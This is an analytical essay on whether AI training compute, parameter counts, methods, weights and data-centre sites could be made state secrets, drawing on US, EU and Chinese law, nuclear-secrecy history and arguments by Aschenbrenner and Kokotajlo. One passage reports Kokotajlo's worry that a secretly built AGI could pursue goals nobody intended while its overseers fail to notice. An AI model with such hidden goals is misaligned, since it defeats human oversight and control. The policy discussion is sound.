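An objective secret is something others can discover, such as the number of neutrons released when a uranium-235 nucleus splits. Explaining one usually takes long reports that only specialists understand. An objective secret never changes, and it may stay secret for years if finding it takes a lot of work. Quist also counts technical information as objective, although engineers can keep improving a technique, and it is only one of several ways to use a fact of nature.

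The physicist Louis Ridenour described two kinds of secret to a Senate committee in February 1946. If he thought of a number and refused to reveal it, nobody could find out what it was, but if he refused to reveal the critical mass of uranium-235, other people would have to measure it themselves.

A parameter count is fairly similar to the number in Ridenour's head. The developer chooses it, it is short, and a thief needs no expertise to repeat it. But outsiders can estimate it, which Quist's definition rules out, and the developer cannot change it after training. Like an invasion date, it loses value with time, because a rival learns little of use from the size of a model that its owner has already replaced.

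A compute budget can be a subjective or an objective secret. A plan to spend 10²⁷ FLOP next spring is subjective, and the developer can still change it. The compute a given method needs to reach a given capability is objective, and a good laboratory can work it out by running small experiments and extrapolating from the results. It resembles a critical mass in that respect, but a critical mass is fixed for a given material and design, while the compute needed for a given capability falls as methods improve.

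A training method is clearly technical information. It takes many pages to describe, hundreds of employees may know parts of it, and a rival can reach the same result in a different way. Ridenour thought secrecy could not protect scientific discoveries for long and that a country should rely on staying ahead, which he called "security by achievement". For technical information such as weapon designs, he thought concealment was useful too.

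Quist believed that trade-secret law protects only objective secrets, because a 1939 definition excluded "single or ephemeral events" in a business, such as the amount of a secret bid or the launch date of a new model. A planned compute budget looks much like those examples. The federal government and nearly every state have since adopted broader definitions, so developers can now reasonably treat their compute and parameter figures as trade secrets.

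### What American law could reach

#### Classification by executive order

Under Executive Order 13526, an official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have the authority to classify, and the information must fall into a category listed in the order. The official must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to describe the damage. The information must also be "owned by, produced by or for", or under the control of, the US government.

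Training figures could fit one of the categories, "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". Whether disclosing them would do enough damage is a matter of judgement, and Quist's chapter *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* calls this the hardest requirement to establish. But if a company trained the model with its own money, the figures normally fail the ownership condition first. The order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to information, so influence over a company does not by itself give the government control of the company's figures. Another of Quist's chapters, *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, cites Defense Department guidance that officials could not classify the product of private research that used no classified information unless the government acquired a proprietary interest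 in it.

If the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, paid a company to train a model, the compute figure for that run would be information produced for the government, so officials could classify it. Officials can also classify their own work about private companies. For example, an agency could classify its estimate of a commercial model's training compute, while the developer remained free to publish the true number.

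Sites are even harder to classify. Quist regards anything visible from a place open to the public as already published, including the outside of a facility and the destinations of its shipments. In one of Quist's examples, the outer shape of a nuclear weapon was classified, so crews attached the weapon to an aircraft behind a screen. They then removed the screen, and the aircraft taxied away with the weapon in plain view.

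Quist also advises against classifying what an adversary could "readily" obtain without spying, and suggests that "readily" should mean with about a person-year of effort or less. By that standard, the cooling capacity of a large American data centre is not worth classifying, since an analyst can estimate it from a satellite image and a permit.

The Espionage Act doesn't cover public facts either. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had compiled reports on the American aircraft industry for a German company before the United States entered the war. His material came from magazines, books, trade fairs and conversations with people in the industry, and the court reasoned that this information was lawfully open to anyone. His reports were much like Epoch AI's database of data centres, though Epoch publishes its findings.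 The ruling would not protect somebody who passed on secret compute figures from a defence contract.

#### The Atomic Energy Act and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act avoids the ownership problem, and in 1979 the government tested how far the Act reached. *The Progressive*, a magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Department of Energy still considered parts of the article Restricted Data.

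On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the article. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. Eight years earlier, in the Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case partly because the material was historical and no statute authorised an injunction, whereas the Atomic Energy Act authorised one in this case.

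The ban lasted about six months. That September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out much of the same design, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published the article in November. No higher court decided whether Congress could make a private citizen's own deductions secret.

The Atomic Energy Act does not cover an AI company's training figures, because a FLOP total contains no information about nuclear weapons. But if a model worked out an unpublished bomb design, the text would probably be Restricted Data, even though no government employee had seen it. The model's parameter count still would not be. If the government tried to stop a company from publishing that number, it would be in much the same position as in the Pentagon Papers case, with no statute authorizing it to do so and a heavy burden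 of proof.

#### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is the clearest example of a US law imposing secrecy on private work outside the nuclear field. When an inventor applies for a patent, defence agencies can ask the patent office to order the invention kept secret, even if the government had no part in it. The order lasts a year and can be renewed, and the inventor can claim compensation. An inventor who discloses the invention can lose the patent rights, be fined and be imprisoned for up to two years. In the early 2020s, about 6,000 orders were in force.

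The NSA used this law against cryptographers in 1978. The patent office issued secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and on a telephone scrambler by Carl Nicolai and three other inventors in Seattle. Both orders caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them within months. By 1981 a study group set up at the NSA's request had recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication.

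The act could cover a training method if a company tried to patent it. A company that relies on trade secrecy never files an application, so the patent office has nothing to act on. The act doesn't cover a parameter count or compute budget, because neither is an invention.

#### Export controls

Export controls apply more directly to private companies. The Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends a controlled item or technology abroad, or shares controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but it announced in May that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

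Export control regulations cover information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A detailed training recipe might qualify if the department listed the models as controlled items. A compute figure alone would fit poorly, since knowing it doesn't enable anyone to build the model. The regulations also generally exempt unclassified technology that its owner makes public. Export controls can therefore stop a company from privately giving a method to a foreign partner, but they are badly suited to stopping it from publishing a compute figure in a technical report.

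### What developers report to governments

European law requires developers to record these figures but not to publish them. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Annex XI of the act lists the contents. They include:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the training method and the main design choices
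- the type, origin and amount of training data
- the compute used for training and the training time
- the energy used, or an estimate based on compute.

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 10 MW site could do that much training in about 29 days at the rate used earlier. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so the public can tell that a listed model is probably large, but not how large. Article 78 requires the authorities to keep trade secrets confidential. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

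A foreign intelligence service would value these files more than any single figure in them. For example, the documentation might record that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP took 29 days and used 70 million kilowatt-hours. Dividing energy by time gives an average power draw of about 100 MW. Even if the file contained no address, a spy could compare that figure with public lists of data centres and rule out every site too small to have hosted the run alone.

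Under Annex XII, developers must also give the parameter count to companies that build products on their models, subject to the protection of trade secrets. But the act exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a state could train a model for its own armed forces without giving the regulator any figures.

If the US government found a way to make training figures secret, American companies selling in Europe would have to give a European regulator figures that their own government forbade them to disclose, get an exception from either the regulator or the US government, or leave the market.

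The United States briefly had a similar federal requirement. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. They also had to report how they protected the model weights. Owners of clusters that reached 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, had to report their location and total computing power. The act can make it a crime for officials to disclose confidential material from such reports, but it does not stop the company from publishing the same facts. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and a proposed rule that would have required quarterly reports never took effect.

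State laws now cover some of the same matters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. The law does not require them to publish a compute total. They may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger national security, provided they explain what kind of material they removed and why. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties.

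Sam McCandlish says most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Any model below that threshold but trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would count as posing systemic risk under European rules but would not meet California's definition of a frontier model.

Another Californian law, AB 2013, comes closer to requiring the missing figures. Developers of generative AI must publish a summary of their training data, including the number of data points, which can be given as a general range. Suppose a developer reports 10 to 100 trillion tokens, and outsiders know the model's active parameters to within a factor of three either way. By the rule of six, the highest possible pretraining compute is then 90 times the lowest. Epoch AI's "speculative" estimates span a factor of about 960, so even this vague disclosure would narrow the range considerably.

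### Access before release in the United States

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, argues that it amounts to licensing in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

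As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information on the framework, according to the technology news site The Information, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies have to hand over training compute or parameter counts. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The article compares this to a secret regulatory regime but gives no reason for the secrecy.

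### The pause in encryption research

The same article, published by Axios on 6 December, describes the first reported case of the government asking the leading laboratories to hold back a line of AI research for national security reasons. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling officials that their models were advancing unexpectedly fast in the mathematics behind encryption. The laboratories had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause this work. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal it.

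A Reuters story, reprinted as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two anonymous sources who said that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November, whereas VandeHei was unsure whether all of them had complied. The NSA was also considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what customers could do, and a first look at important findings.

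Accounts differ on how much pressure the NSA applied. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat* (2026) describes a directive that would also cut off academic researchers' access to AI tools for this work. Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) reports that the NSA disputes that it asked companies to pause.

On 2 December the NSA urged an immediate move to newer encryption after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have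 restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. The statement does not mention a pause.

Cryptology is one of the oldest subjects of government secrecy, and Executive Order 13526 lists it by name. But the government does not own a cryptographic weakness that a private laboratory finds at its own expense, just as it does not own a parameter count. Such a weakness is not nuclear information, and the patent office has no authority over it unless someone files for a patent. Democracy Now! reports that the NSA's legal authority is unclear, and Reuters could not determine whether the agency intended its proposals as formal requirements. The companies seem to have complied because they agreed with the government, or because they wanted to stay on good terms with an administration that can delay their models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,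 said publicly that the government was right to decide who sees such work.

In Quist's terms, the weaknesses are objective secrets. The joint statement says that they "have always existed" in the mathematics, and that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Geo News quotes Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, as saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If so, a pause could use up much of the lead it was meant to protect, unless the fear of theft is well founded.

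Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that people can fix only the weaknesses that someone has found. One example is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption device that would have let the government read messages. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the Clinton administration eventually dropped the plan. The example supports open testing of new designs, but it is less helpful for deciding when to publish an attack on a system that banks still use, because a delay gives the banks time to replace it.

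None of these accounts mentions a request to hide parameter counts or training compute. But the episode suggests that a compute figure could be sensitive when it describes an attack. If a laboratory disclosed how many operations it would need to break a widely used cipher, a rival could work out whether its own chips would need a month or a century to do it. A government could protect that figure without hiding the size of every commercial model.

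### State secrets and travel limits in China

Unlike American law, Chinese law can make information a state secret even if the government does not own it. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, covers information about science and technology, defence, diplomacy and the economy whose disclosure could harm national security or interests. An authorised body must designate the information, so a private laboratory's parameter count is not automatically a state secret. But the categories are broad, and people outside the government may not know what officials have designated. Passing state secrets abroad can be punished by life imprisonment or, in the gravest cases, death.

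In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison for helping an American consultancy buy a database on the Chinese oil industry, which included the locations of more than 30,000 wells. Xue maintained that the data was commercial and that the authorities had classified it only after the sale. Someone who sold a detailed list of Chinese AI data centres to a foreign buyer could face a similar charge, whereas the *Heine* decision would probably protect someone who compiled a list of American ones from public sources.

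The law also requires people whose jobs give them access to state secrets to get approval before going abroad, and this restriction can continue for a time after they leave the job. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about the country's progress. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports and could not travel freely. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that the state secrets law was the basis for these measures.

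If the reports are accurate, China was more concerned about the methods its researchers know than about the size of their models. DeepSeek had published its parameter count, token count and chip-hours a few months earlier, and it has continued to release open weights.

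## The case for making frontier training a state secret, premise by premise

American law gives the government few ways to stop a private developer from publishing facts about its own training runs. Congress could change that, but the argument for doing so needs five premises:

1. Frontier AI will matter to national security as much as major weapons do.
2. The information would materially help an adversary.
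3. The adversary could not readily get it in another way.
4. Disclosing it would do more harm than good.
5. A state would protect it better than a company can.

All five premises have to hold for the same piece of information. A premise might hold for a model's weights but not for a data centre's address, so weights, methods, scale figures and sites need to be assessed separately.

### Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs

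Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI might arrive by about 2027 and wanted the United States to guard model weights and "algorithmic secrets", by which he meant training methods, as closely as the plans for its B-21 bomber. He also wanted data centres guarded like military bases, but he did not ask anyone to hide their locations or how many operations a training run takes.

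He considered the methods more urgent. By his estimate they become about three times as efficient every year, so a country that kept a two-year lead could do with a 100 MW site what others would need 1,000 MW to do. He thought export controls had raised Chinese developers' computing costs perhaps threefold, an increase that leaked methods could easily cancel out. He expected weights to become more valuable later. His worst case was the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself, because the thief could immediately use it to develop a successor.

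Aschenbrenner argued that only a government could stop a determined state from stealing frontier AI secrets, because it can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the NSA's expertise. He cited an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably still steal the weights even if a private company ran a crash security programme, and that only something like a government project would bring the risk below 10 per cent. Such security would slow research down, but Aschenbrenner argued that a country is better off working at 90 per cent of full speed and keeping its results than working at full speed and losing them all.

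### Does frontier AI matter as much as major weapons?

The best recent evidence for the first premise is that unreleased models have found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. A state that found such weaknesses first could read its rivals' messages, and governments have guarded that ability as closely as any weapon.

But many things matter to national defence. In the *Heine* case, the appeals court listed steel production, farm acreage and engineering schools among the facts that become important in a modern war. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits* recounts that the court would not treat them all as defence information, because that would cover practically the whole economy. A model that mostly writes software and answers customers' questions is more like these parts of the civilian economy than like a weapon.

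Unlike steel, a sufficiently capable model will find weaknesses in encryption for anyone who has the file and enough chips. The comparison with weapons is therefore reasonable for the weights of such a model, and nearly as reasonable for the methods that produced it. It is much weaker for scale and location, because the United States can protect a major weapon without hiding its price or where it is built. The B-21 bomber's design is secret, but the US Air Force has published a target price for each aircraft, and Northrop Grumman is publicly known to assemble them in Palmdale, California.

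### Would the information help an adversary?

Stolen weights give a rival the model itself. One could object that the model soon goes out of date and that the rival still needs chips to run it. Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4 without its training recipe would not have helped China much. The objection weakens as models become able to improve their successors, because a stolen model could then help the rival keep up.

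The objection to protecting methods is that the most valuable part may be hard to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what AI policymakers might learn from the atomic spies, points out that good researchers have a feel for which problems are worth pursuing, and that this is hard to write down. A bomb design was much easier to pass on. But Soviet spies also delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project, enough to convey a lot of engineering detail. A rival can also hire researchers who have this feel for problems.

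The strongest evidence that scale figures would help a rival comes from the Smyth Report, the official account of the atomic bomb project, which the US government released on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. It disclosed how large the effort had been and gave Soviet engineers a general guide to separating uranium isotopes, along with a checklist of problems to solve. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, thought the important secrets were the advanced technical ones, but his critics thought even the outlines would save a rival time. The historian Michael Gordin, whom the espionage study cites, judges that the critics were more right than wrong.

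A rival can learn much less from a compute figure than from the Smyth Report, because the figure doesn't describe a process or the problems along the way. It is useful mainly for planning and for measuring a lead, but it could also help confirm stolen information. Two spies gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and the second copy reassured scientists who feared that the first might be American disinformation. A rival that had stolen a training recipe could make a similar check by estimating how much compute the recipe should take and comparing that with the published total. Scale figures are therefore probably most useful to a rival that already has the method.

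The address of a site does not help anyone copy a model. Its value is to saboteurs and spies.

### Could the adversary get it another way?

The Manhattan Project's leaders used a numerical rule to decide what could go into the Smyth Report. They would release a fact if 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory. Quist thinks the rule is still good for measurements whose principles are known. It is much more permissive than the limit of one person-year he suggests for information an adversary could get "readily".

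By either standard, the location of a large commercial site fails the third premise, because analysts at Epoch AI have mapped dozens of them from public sources. A rough parameter count fails the 15-scientist test too. Outsiders can also learn what developers spend. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 billion would rent 5 billion chip-hours, and H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. But that is around 70 times the ceiling Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave for most of the company's 2026 models, and much of the money presumably paid for serving customers, so the budget limits the size of a training run only very loosely. A rival cannot readily get the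 exact compute total for a recent model, so the premise holds for that figure.

A rival cannot reproduce a particular weights file through research, although it can train an imitation on the model's answers. It is harder to judge whether rivals could find the training methods themselves, because the work takes far more than 15 scientist-years but the leading Chinese laboratories have many more than 15 scientists to do it.

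The history of the atomic bomb suggests that keeping methods secret delays rivals by a few years at best. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of the American plutonium design. The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so espionage would have saved two or three years. Gordin doubts that it saved much time, because Soviet scientists checked everything they received so laboriously, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and might well become known within one. Quist contrasts this with the view of Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research and pointed to an anti-submarine technique that stayed secret for years.

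Aschenbrenner expected American companies to be years ahead if they could keep their methods secret, but predicted in 2024 that they would leak the key ones to China within 12 to 24 months. By late 2026, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A gap that short is what one would expect if the methods had leaked, but also if Chinese researchers had found equally good ones themselves.

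#### Fermi's graphite and Flyorov's journals

Keeping a single number secret may have greatly hindered Germany's wartime nuclear project. In autumn 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi, in the United States, measured how many neutrons graphite absorbs and found that it could be used in a reactor. Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later the German physicist Walther Bothe made the same measurement, got it wrong and concluded that graphite would not work. German scientists pursued heavy water instead, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed their project, and that Fermi's figure would have corrected it. Some historians give the mistake less weight, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced it to impurities, and officials then judged that pure graphite would cost too much.

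A compute figure could correct a similar mistake by showing a rival that it was pursuing the wrong route. For example, the rival might be preparing an enormous pretraining run when the leader had got its results from a modest one and a great deal of reinforcement learning. A breakdown of compute by training stage would reveal this, but a single total might not.

Withholding information can also reveal something. During the war, the editors of the American journal *Physical Review* held back papers relevant to the bomb until 1946, according to APS News (2024). In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched the journals for work on nuclear fission and found that British, American and German scientists had published nothing on it for two years. He concluded they must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, as the Linda Hall Library recounts.

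Flyorov was right about the Americans and the British, but people often draw too much from the story. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet intelligence had also reported on the British and American work soon after Germany invaded in June 1941, as Högselius and Klüppelberg describe in *Bomb Geographies*, so the Kremlin had a better source than the journals.

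When physicists stopped publishing on fission, their silence was informative because they had published freely until then. AI developers have withheld their compute figures since 2023, mostly for commercial reasons, so a rival can infer very little from another undisclosed figure. It could infer more if a government ordered secrecy and companies all stopped discussing a subject at once.

### Would disclosure do more harm than good?

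Officials do not have to weigh the benefits of disclosure before they classify something. President Carter's order of 1978 required it for some declassification decisions, but President Reagan's replacement dropped the test in 1982, after judges began to second-guess officials. Quist thinks they should weigh the benefits anyway and proposes five standards in *Balancing Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*. The more important the subject is to national security, the stronger the case for disclosure has to be:

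- If the subject is crucial, officials should classify the information unless they are certain beyond a reasonable doubt that releasing it would not help an adversary. They give no weight to the benefits.
- If it is very important, they should leave the information open only if the benefits outweigh the risks beyond a reasonable doubt.
- If it is very important but also has major commercial or scientific uses, the benefits need only clearly outweigh the risks.
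- If it is merely important, they should classify the information if the risks outweigh the benefits at all.
- If it is important and would contribute a great deal to public debate, they should classify it only if the risks clearly outweigh the benefits.

When the risks and benefits of disclosure are too uncertain to compare, Quist favors the status quo, which outside the nuclear field means leaving the information open. Quist also counts only damage to national security as a risk, but anything good for the country as a benefit.

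The standards do not mention AI, so someone has to decide where each kind of information belongs. This is one reasonable way to do it:

| Information | Closest standard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a model well ahead of anything freely available | Crucial | Secret |
| New training methods | Very important, with major commercial uses | Secret unless the benefits clearly outweigh the risks |
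| Scale figures for commercial models | Important, with a large contribution to public debate | Open unless the risks clearly outweigh the benefits |
| Addresses of large commercial sites | Important | Open, since disclosure adds almost no risk |

The third row is the most open to dispute. An official who thought compute figures were as important as the methods would start from a presumption of secrecy. Whether the figures stayed secret would then depend on how much the public would gain from seeing them.

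#### Hardware or know-how

Ritchie makes the most specific case for publication. AI has improved because developers use more compute and because they have learned to use it better. More compute requires chip factories, power stations and grid connections, which take years to build and which governments or local residents can delay. Better know-how doesn't face these limits. If it accounts for most of the progress, models could keep improving so quickly that governments have little time to react.

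The fuller article with Bachler and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina compares this to living through the Industrial Revolution. To judge how far growth could go, people needed to know whether it came from better machines or from longer working hours, which can't exceed 24 a day.

Outside estimates of training compute are too imprecise to show how much a developer's methods have improved. Suppose that matching this year's model with the old methods would have taken 20 times the compute of last year's model. If this year's model actually used 4.3 times as much compute as last year's, better methods account for the remaining factor of about 4.7. But if the estimate of this year's compute could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way, the methods might be 140 times as efficient as before, or only about a sixth as efficient. The second possibility is absurd, but the calculation cannot exclude it. Our World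 in Data estimates that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010, so a thirtyfold error is equivalent to more than two years of growth.

Publication would not fully settle the matter. Developers would have to agree on what to count, and some of the know-how goes into better data, which a FLOP total does not describe. A more awkward problem is that a rival deciding whether to buy chips or steal methods would use the same calculation that Ritchie wants the public to be able to make.

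However, the public can use less precise and less recent figures than a rival would want, because it needs to see a trend over several years and many models. A rival gains most from an exact figure for one company's newest model.

#### Kokotajlo on training AGI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is worried that companies will hide AGI itself, a larger secret than the amount of compute used in training. In the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he predicts that a company that develops AGI will conceal it for months while using it to build more powerful systems. He guessed that developers already had new capabilities for three to nine months before announcing them.

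Kokotajlo expects that in such a project only a few dozen people would check whether the system could be trusted, and that an even smaller group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. He thinks this group would most likely end up with a system that has goals nobody intended, and would not realise it. If the system did work as intended, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

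He once thought openness would intensify the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race as hard as they could regardless, and that Chinese intelligence would find out about an American project even if the American public did not. He notes that the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project even though it was kept hidden from Congress.

The case for secrecy depends mainly on whether openness would make rivals move faster. The history Kokotajlo cites gives him less support here, because the early intelligence reports did make the Kremlin take atomic research more seriously. By 2026, however, no major government needs to be told that AGI is worth pursuing. It might still learn which research direction has worked, which is a real drawback of openness, and Kokotajlo acknowledges that disclosure would give some bad actors information sooner.

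He wants developers to publish how capable their internal models are and why they believe them to be safe, and to let at least 10,000 outside researchers test those models under close monitoring. He does not propose releasing the weights, so developers could keep those secret, and probably many of their methods too. His proposals also don't directly require developers to disclose training compute, although publishing the total would make it harder to hide a very large training run.

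#### Science, competition and public control

Secrecy also slows the country that imposes it. According to Quist, classified projects have trouble recruiting good scientists, wait months for security clearances and miss errors because few outsiders can review the work. Published figures on model size and training compute helped researchers discover in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large for the compute they used. If those figures had been classified, American developers without access to them might have wasted compute for longer.

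In November 1945 a committee of Manhattan Project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, saw good reasons to control much of the science closely if war was likely within five or ten years. But it warned that such control would weaken the country disastrously over perhaps twenty years.

The case for secrecy also depends on the size of the lead. Quist reports the general opinion that a country far ahead should classify its technology, while one that is level or slightly ahead should keep it open, because it gains more from faster progress than it loses by helping its rival. Aschenbrenner assumed that American companies could be years ahead. If their lead is closer to 90 days, the case for classifying their methods is weaker than he thought, though it remains strong for an unusual discovery that a rival is unlikely to make soon.

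Secrecy rules would favour large companies, which can afford guarded buildings and cleared staff. In one procurement that Quist describes, a part cost about $1,800 from a cleared contractor and at most $854 from an uncleared one. A small developer such as Magic might not be able to afford such security. University researchers would probably lose all access.

The public would also have less say. Quist distinguishes technical details, which people rarely need to debate policy, from information about long-term choices, which they do need. A training recipe is mostly technical detail, but how much computing and electricity AI uses bears on long-term choices, since communities have to decide whether to accept the power lines. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* makes the related complaint that treating access to frontier AI as a security matter leaves most people outside Silicon Valley and a small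 part of Washington with little influence.

### Would a state keep the secrets better?

Companies have had poor security. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2025) cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which found weaknesses at every stage of model development, including ways to paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000. According to Delaney and Acharya's *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and learned how its researchers designed their models. They argue that the market will not fix poor security, because strict security slows a company down while its competitors carry on, and because some of the work, such as repairing widely used free software, also benefits companies that don't pay for it.

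OpenAI says in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has capabilities no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence.

But government control did not keep Soviet spies out of the Manhattan Project. Fewer than one in a thousand of its employees were Soviet agents, yet two of them, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, passed on the plutonium bomb design. Leslie Groves, who directed the project, also worried about discovery at home, especially that Congress would learn of the enormous budget and cut it off. The historian Alex Wellerstein, cited in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, concludes that the project's security succeeded against the Axis powers and the American public but failed against the Soviet Union. The US government has failed to protect secrets since then, too, and Aschenbrenner's own list of what foreign intelligence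 services can do includes the theft of 22 million of its security clearance files.

The Manhattan Project needed scientists too badly to be selective, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union. AI developers have a similar problem. By some measures, nearly half of top researchers are originally from China, according to *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025), and many of them might never get a security clearance. Excluding people can also backfire. During the Cold War, the United States deported the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen on unproven suspicions of spying, and he went on to build missiles for China.

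For weights, there is a good reply. Sella Nevo, who led a study by the research institute RAND on securing them, told Tschirhart and Stockton that only small groups need to work under the strictest conditions, because most of a laboratory's staff never need to read the full model's weights. A company could therefore keep its researchers while holding the weights under strict security.

Methods are harder to secure because, according to a later RAND report, they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Aschenbrenner believes that only dozens of people need the details of a given breakthrough, although thousands have access. Quist models the risk of espionage as proportional to the number of people who know a secret. On that assumption, reducing the number from 3,000 to 30 would cut the risk by a factor of 100, but the other 2,970 researchers would be unable to use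 the discovery.

None of this matters much for scale figures. Companies already keep the exact totals fairly secret, so a secrecy law would mainly stop them from releasing the totals deliberately. To do more, the law would also have to bind outsiders, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon designs. Such a law could make it a crime for Epoch AI to publish an estimate based on a satellite photograph, but a foreign analyst could still make the same estimate.

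The fifth premise therefore supports government help with security more than it supports state secrecy. Officials could warn a company about foreign hackers, test its defences and vet the few people who handle the weights without restricting what it publishes. A legal ban is mainly useful against employees who would sell or leak a method despite the existing penalties for stealing trade secrets.

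### Options between secrecy and publication

Scale figures have some value to a rival and considerable value to the public, so the best policy may be to release them in a limited form.

Under confidential reporting, developers would give the figures to a government that keeps them secret, as European law already requires on request. Delaney and Acharya want the US government to demand more information about companies' most capable internal models and their security plans. Officials could then see where progress comes from without revealing it to a rival. This would not resolve Ritchie's complaint that only the companies and a handful of regulators have the numbers now, though a regulator could partly address it by publishing an industry average.

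The government can publish some of the rules even if it keeps the reports secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that Washington keep its tests of frontier models classified but announce a compute or capability threshold, so developers know whether their models are subject to review.

Labs could publish compute figures after a delay, as *Physical Review* did with its wartime papers. If training compute keeps growing 4.3-fold a year, a figure published after 12 months would describe a model trained with less than a quarter of the newest model's compute. It would still be useful for studying the trend, but outsiders would learn of sudden changes a year late. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in early 2026, and under a 12-month rule outsiders would have learned of it only in 2027.

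The end date has to be fixed in advance. Wellerstein warns that government controls on information tend not to go away quickly.

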